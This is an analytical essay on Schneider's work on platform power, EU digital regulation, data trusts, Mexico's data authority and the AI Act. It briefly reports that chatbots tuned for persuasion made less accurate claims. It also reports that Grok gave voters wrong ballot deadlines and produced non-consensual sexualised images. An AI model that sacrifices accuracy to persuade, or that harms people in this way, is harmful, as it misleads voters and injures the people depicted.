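Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility, because they targeted the posts most likely to cause it. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile, as did about a tenth of the posts in the average feed. The effect was only two degrees, though the researchers compare it to about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. They measured it the day after a week-long treatment, so it may have faded soon afterwards. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey at the end.

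The experiment also bears on Schneider's point about advertising. If hostility kept people scrolling, people with a calmer feed should have spent less time on X. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, although they could have missed a small change with their sample. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. A platform might therefore be able to show much less hostility without losing much advertising revenue. The researchers nevertheless think X's algorithm probably amplifies hostile posts, because it favours posts that get engagement and political posts get more of it.

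Neither experiment on X recorded how anyone voted. Together with the Meta studies, they show that ranking changes what people see and can sometimes change what they think.

### Persuasion by chatbot

A chatbot can argue with someone directly and answer their objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Many of them talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive version shifted opinions by about 16 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

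These effects are far larger than those of the feeds, though the scales and situations differ. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine for pay, whereas a voter who is tired of politics can end such a conversation or never start one. The outcome was also an opinion on one issue, which a person may change without changing parties.

Tailoring arguments to the individual made AI models only slightly more persuasive. Additional training for persuasion raised their persuasive effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by as much as 27 percent. The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

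Schneider's worry about political manipulation should therefore shift from personal data to the design of the models themselves. In the Cambridge Analytica story, power comes from knowing each voter's weaknesses. But a developer who decides how a model argues with everyone could influence people while knowing almost nothing about them, and data protection law would do little to prevent that.

### Influence campaigns and election information

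Foreign influence campaigns already use chatbots, though mostly to produce material for older methods. In May 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that it had banned accounts behind several such campaigns, including Russian and Iranian ones, which used its models to write and translate comments and articles. That August it banned the accounts of another Iranian operation, which had produced social media comments as well as articles for websites posing as American news outlets. OpenAI said most of the operation's social media posts received few or no likes or shares.

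Likes and shares don't measure belief, but such low numbers suggest that propaganda doesn't gain an audience just because chatbots make it easier to write. Schneider's argument concerns the platforms that control how widely it spreads.

Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. In August 2024, the chief election officials of five American states complained to X's owner, Elon Musk, that the platform's chatbot, Grok, had given wrong ballot deadlines for several states.

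A wrong answer of this kind could keep someone from voting without changing their opinions. For example, a person who is given the wrong registration deadline may miss the real one. Schneider's 2020 article does not account for such errors, since she describes people who spread falsehoods on purpose and platforms that profit from attention.

### Who pays for journalism

Schneider's newer work on the media concerns the survival of newspapers, whose decline she had noted in 2020. She once checked facts for the German magazine Stern. According to the University of Hamburg, she and four coauthors wrote a chapter in 2025 on how large platforms affect the media for *Big Tech and Media Sustainability*, a UNESCO guide for African media. That September, she gave a talk in Antwerp on strengthening quality journalism by combining copyright, competition and data protection law.

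Copyright can entitle publishers to payment when a platform or an AI developer uses their articles. Competition law can make a dominant platform negotiate with publishers, which would help a small newspaper that needs readers from Google and can hardly refuse its terms. Data protection can limit how closely platforms track people, which would reduce their advantage over newspapers in selling advertising. Combining these laws makes sense because each has gaps. For example, a right to payment is worth little to a publisher too weak to bargain, and strict limits on tracking would also hurt newspapers that sell targeted advertising.

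Making platforms pay for news also carries risks. When Canada passed a law requiring this in 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. Publishers that depend on a platform's money may also find it harder to criticise that platform. Platforms are only part of the reason newspapers have declined. Advertising revenue at American newspapers had peaked by 2006, when Facebook was two years old, and classified advertisements were already moving to free websites.

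There is a case for supporting journalism even without proof that algorithms change votes. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm demoted posts by traditional media, so a newspaper can lose readers on the platform even if nobody's opinions change. If the newspaper then closes, its town may have no one left to report on the council.

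## Whether democratic governments can regulate platforms and AI

Schneider wants elected governments to limit the power of platforms, which assumes that they still can. In her 2025 report, she warns that if the European Union cannot rein in technology companies as China has, people will conclude that only authoritarian governments, or the companies themselves, can govern the digital economy. It is hard to dispute that companies already govern part of it, because an app store's terms are rules whether or not a parliament has voted on them, but it is less certain that democracies can take over that role.

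### Who controls data in three models

Schneider distinguished the American, Chinese and European models in 2020, and in 2025 she compared them by who controls data. She acknowledges that this simplifies matters.

| Model | Who controls data | Main weakness, according to Schneider |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Private companies | Lobbying and political deadlock have blocked a federal privacy law |
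| China | The state | Censorship, surveillance and severe penalties for dissent |
| European Union | The individual, through legal rights | Slow enforcement, and few large technology firms of its own |

The EU calls its approach a Third Way and aims for digital sovereignty, which for Schneider means that Europe follows neither the United States nor China.

The European entry in the table describes a legal aim more than a fact. A WhatsApp user in Hamburg has rights over data that an American company still holds. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, therefore argued in 2020 that only two systems exist, an authoritarian one in China and a privatised one that covers both the United States and Europe. Schneider, who sees the Third Way as still partly a plan, comes close to conceding this when she warns that companies may turn out to be in charge in the EU as well as the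 United States.

The American entry is also out of date, because a government that subsidises an industry and works closely with its leaders is no longer leaving the market alone. Schneider notes that the Biden administration pursued antitrust cases and subsidised chip factories, and that the heads of the big technology companies then allied themselves with Donald Trump.

### How European rules spread

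Schneider's hopes for the Third Way depend heavily on the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules abroad. The rules can spread when a company applies them to all its customers because running separate versions of a service is expensive. They can also spread when another country passes a law modelled on the EU's, sometimes because its exporters already follow EU rules and want their domestic competitors to do the same.

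The first route works only if maintaining a second version costs a company more than it would earn from looser rules elsewhere. Otherwise, the company can limit changes to the places that require them, as Apple did with its app store rules. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones. Apple allowed them in the EU in 2024 but kept its old rules elsewhere. It allowed them in Japan in December 2025, when a Japanese law required it to. Schneider herself has come to doubt the first route. In 2020 she wrote that applying the stricter European rules worldwide seemed far more efficient for companies, but in her 2025 report she mentions anecdotal evidence that platforms adapt to each country's laws and exploit the gaps, and calls for more research.

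For the second route, she cites the 160 countries that now have data protection laws. She calls this a success story for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. But by her earlier figures, 120 countries already had such laws that year, so the GDPR can't explain most of them. It has, however, influenced how some countries revised theirs.

A copied law may also serve a different purpose from the original. India's 2023 data protection act lets the government exempt itself on broad grounds such as public order, and Schneider reports criticism that the act strengthens the state more than citizens. South Africa's regulator has acted against government departments and Meta, but it can fine a company at most 10 million rand, about half a million euros.

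### Trustees instead of owners

Legal rights over data are of limited use if people must read hundreds of privacy notices to exercise them. In *Digital sovereignty and governance in the data economy*, Schneider favours trusteeship over the proposal to make data property that people could sell. She compares four ideal types, which she also discussed in a 2019 chapter in German. Data can be a private good that the market regulates, a public good that the state regulates, a common good that a community manages, or something that a trustee looks after.

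A trustee might be useful if, for example, the phones of 100,000 people in a city recorded where they travel and these data could improve the bus routes.

- In a market, each person could sell their own record, but one record is worth very little and its owner has no bargaining power. Some people would also sell information about others, such as who travels with them.
- A state agency could plan the buses well, but the police might want the same data.
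- A community of users could decide together what to allow, if enough of them came to the meetings.
- A trustee with a legal duty to these people could bargain for all of them at once, give the bus company what it needs and turn away an insurer.

The trustee needs funding, however. If the companies that want the data pay its fees, it has a reason to approve their requests, and if the state pays, it may find it hard to refuse the police. In *Emerging models of data governance in the age of datafication*, Micheli, Ponti and colleagues find public data trusts among the models emerging in practice, alongside data cooperatives, data sharing pools and personal data sovereignty. When a public body acts as trustee, the separation Schneider draws between state and trustee is weaker.

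A trust also needs data to manage, and platforms have little reason to hand theirs over. EU law helps to some extent. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let users transfer their data to other services, and the Data Governance Act forbids registered data intermediaries from using the data they handle for their own purposes. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed making registration voluntary.

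### Mexico as a test of European influence

Mexico is a good test of the Brussels effect because it has European-style data laws and an economy tied to the United States. Schneider spent February and March 2020 in Mexico City, where she interviewed experts, observed events and studied documents. She published a fuller account as a chapter in Bogner, Decker and colleagues' *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Demokratie* (2022). Her eight listed interviewees include officials, academics and campaigners but nobody from a company, so her account of how businesses behave is second-hand.

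Schneider found that Mexico combined two models, following the United States in business matters and Europe in data protection. Its 2010 law for companies drew on a 1995 EU directive, and its stricter 2017 law for public bodies drew on the GDPR. But the American platforms maintained that their legal seat was in California and that Mexican data law did not apply to them. Mexican companies threatened to move their data centres to the United States if the authorities enforced the rules too rigidly. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada prevents Mexico from requiring companies to keep data in the country, but Mexican firms that sell to Europe have to follow the GDPR.

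Schneider called INAI, Mexico's data protection authority, strong and autonomous, but her own figures suggest otherwise. About 100 of its 600 employees worked on data protection, and they supervised more than four million businesses, about 40,000 each, and thousands of public institutions. There were only 251 complaints in 2018. Campaigners told her INAI was too timid, and companies it fined usually appealed through several levels.

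She also reported that the government disliked INAI's independence and was considering moving data protection to the economy ministry, where critics feared that business would capture it. A constitutional reform abolished INAI in December 2024, and in March 2025 its data protection work passed to the anti-corruption ministry instead. Citizens kept their rights to see, correct and delete their data, but the ministry that now supervises how the rest of the government handles personal data answers to the same president.

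Schneider also expected that joining an updated data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, would push Mexico towards stricter rules. That is now less likely, because the treaty requires an independent supervisory authority, which Mexico has just given up. European influence helped Mexico write good laws, but it couldn't stop the government from getting rid of the authority that enforced them.

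Not every Mexican campaigner wanted more European rules. The free-speech organisation Artículo 19 opposed a right to be forgotten, which lets people have search engines remove links about them, because it expected politicians to use the right against reports of corruption. This objection is serious where corrupt politicians have a lot to hide.

### How public pressure led to bans on some uses of AI

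Schneider's 2025 article with Catharina Rudschies traces how public pressure led to the bans in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The EU had first relied on voluntary ethics codes. *The European Union's AI Act*, a history and critique of the law, says that concern about the manipulation of voters through targeted advertising was particularly important in the move to binding rules. The Cambridge Analytica affair may therefore have had more effect on European law than on any election.

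The Commission's 2021 draft proposed to ban a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and some police use of live face recognition. Forty members of the European Parliament from different parties called instead for an outright ban on face recognition in public places, and in December 2022, 163 civil society organisations called the draft inadequate, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act*. Researchers wanted the ban on social scoring to cover companies too, and *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) records that lawmakers took up some of these requests.

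The final law bans social scoring by companies as well as governments. It also bans using software to infer emotions at work or in schools, scraping facial images to build databases, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Campaigners got less of what they wanted on face recognition. The law generally prohibits the police from using it live in public, but *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) describes the exceptions as broad. This pattern is consistent with public pressure having worked, and having worked best where police interests were least affected.

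The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a web page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. They do not cover systems used solely for national security, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch points out that European companies are still allowed to export banned systems. The Brussels effect is unlikely to prevent these exports. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that companies would mostly keep banned products off the EU market, although a ban might also damage a product's reputation elsewhere.

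A newer case supports the argument about public pressure even better. Early in 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused worldwide outrage by producing sexualised images of people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that by May, the European Parliament and the member states had agreed to ban AI systems that make such images. Public anger can evidently produce a ban within months when the harm is easy to picture, but few people are likely to be as angry about a credit score they never see.

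### Objections and Schneider's replies

Many critics think that EU rules hold back innovation. A 2024 report to the Commission by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, blamed Europe's technological lag partly on complicated regulation and partly on low investment. Evidence that regulation plays a part comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, in which Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps presumably collected data they did not need, which the law was meant to stop, but others may have disappeared because their developers could not afford a lawyer.

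Schneider replies, following Bradford, that a fragmented market and a shortage of capital explain more of Europe's lag than regulation does. The history of the largest firms supports her. Google, Amazon and Facebook all grew large long before the GDPR, so it can't be why none of them is European. The law may still be costly for newer firms, but she does not estimate that cost.

She also fears that weaker rules would undermine trust. The Center for the Governance of Change's *Shaping the Digital Battleground* (2025), a policy brief based on her report, accepts that some simplification is necessary but puts alliances with other democracies ahead of deregulation. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study based on 15 interviews and a workshop, looks for ways to simplify within the AI Act itself, and the accompanying policy brief describes the EU's digital laws as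 entangled and partly contradictory. Simplifying these laws by removing contradictions need not take away anyone's rights. Schneider asks for better coordination between the authorities, which would help make enforcement more consistent but would not resolve contradictions in the laws themselves.

Schneider responds to Schaake that Europe will no longer belong to the privatised system if the EU enforces its laws firmly enough. She also recommends alliances with countries such as Japan, Canada, Brazil and South Africa, since many governments want to limit the same companies. Brazil has shown that a single country can sometimes enforce its rules against a platform. A Supreme Court judge blocked X in August 2024, and the platform returned in October after Musk paid a fine and named a legal representative.

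Schneider has less to offer critics who doubt that sovereignty is the right goal. Rostalski and Thiel warned against confusing sovereignty with democracy. China, for example, promotes "cyber sovereignty" abroad but is not a democracy. It is also unclear who is supposed to be sovereign. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* finds that writers apply the term to states, companies, universities and individuals. Schneider's position is clearly different from China's because she ties sovereignty to fundamental rights, but a government can respect people's rights and still give them no say in how technology develops.

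Richard Youngs, a scholar of European democracy, argues for giving citizens more power, an objection Schneider leaves largely unanswered. Her 2025 recommendations are mostly for officials and include an EU ambassador for digital affairs, more digital attachés and better-staffed agencies. She does ask the EU to consult civil society, and she supports public digital infrastructure. None of her six recommendations concerns data trusts, which could have been her best reply to Youngs because citizens might choose or dismiss the trustees.

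### What enforcement has achieved

In her 2020 article, Schneider cited four European cases as evidence that the EU could act against large companies. The courts have since ruled on all of them.

| Case | Commission's decision | What the EU courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | €2.42 billion fine, 2017 | Upheld it in 2024 |
| Google Android | €4.34 billion fine, 2018 | Cut it to €4.125 billion in 2022; Google appealed again |
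| Google AdSense | €1.49 billion fine, 2019 | Annulled it in 2024 |
| Apple's taxes in Ireland | €13 billion in back taxes, 2016 | Annulled the decision in 2020, restored it in 2024 |

The amounts are the Commission's. Schneider gives the Google Shopping fine as €2.24 billion, apparently because she transposed two digits.

The Commission has mostly won, but slowly. It opened the Google Shopping case in November 2010 and got its final judgment almost 14 years later, and Google dominated European search throughout. The Digital Markets Act was meant to be faster because it sets out in advance what the largest platforms may not do. Under it, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025. Each fine was less than 0.2 percent of the company's annual revenue, though the Act allows up to 10 percent. Changes in conduct may matter more than the fines. Meta agreed to offer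 Europeans a choice of less personalised advertising from January 2026, which affects the profiling that Schneider criticises.

In December 2025, X received the first fine under the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and transparency. It was fined €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to its data, which they need to find out what ranking algorithms do. Columbia World Projects' *Digital Platform Governance at a Crossroads* (2026), a conference summary, nevertheless concludes that platforms still decide which data outsiders see.

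GDPR enforcement was also slow. The largest fine in Schneider's 2025 report is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's authority imposed on Meta in 2023, a little over a quarter of the legal maximum.

American courts have done more than Schneider's "libertarian" label suggests. One of the inquiries she described as just beginning led to a ruling in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later, the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. Although it came from outside the Third Way, that order directly addresses the control of data, which Schneider considers a main source of platform power.

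### The turn towards deregulation

European regulators also face pressure from Washington. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have helped weaken a code of practice for AI developers. In December 2025, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

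The EU has begun to loosen its rules, against Schneider's advice. In early 2025 the Commission withdrew planned laws on liability for harm caused by AI and on the privacy of electronic communications. That November it proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to existing laws. The package would narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI on such data. Parliament settled its position on the AI Act in March 2026 but was still working on the other proposals in the package, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

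The changes to the AI Act moved faster. On 16 June 2026, Parliament approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026). The same vote banned the image generators and delayed large parts of the Act, including its rules for high-risk systems. Those rules were due in August 2026, and the Commission had proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. They cover software used to score borrowers, sort job applicants and price health insurance, which are the uses of profiling that worried Schneider in 2020.
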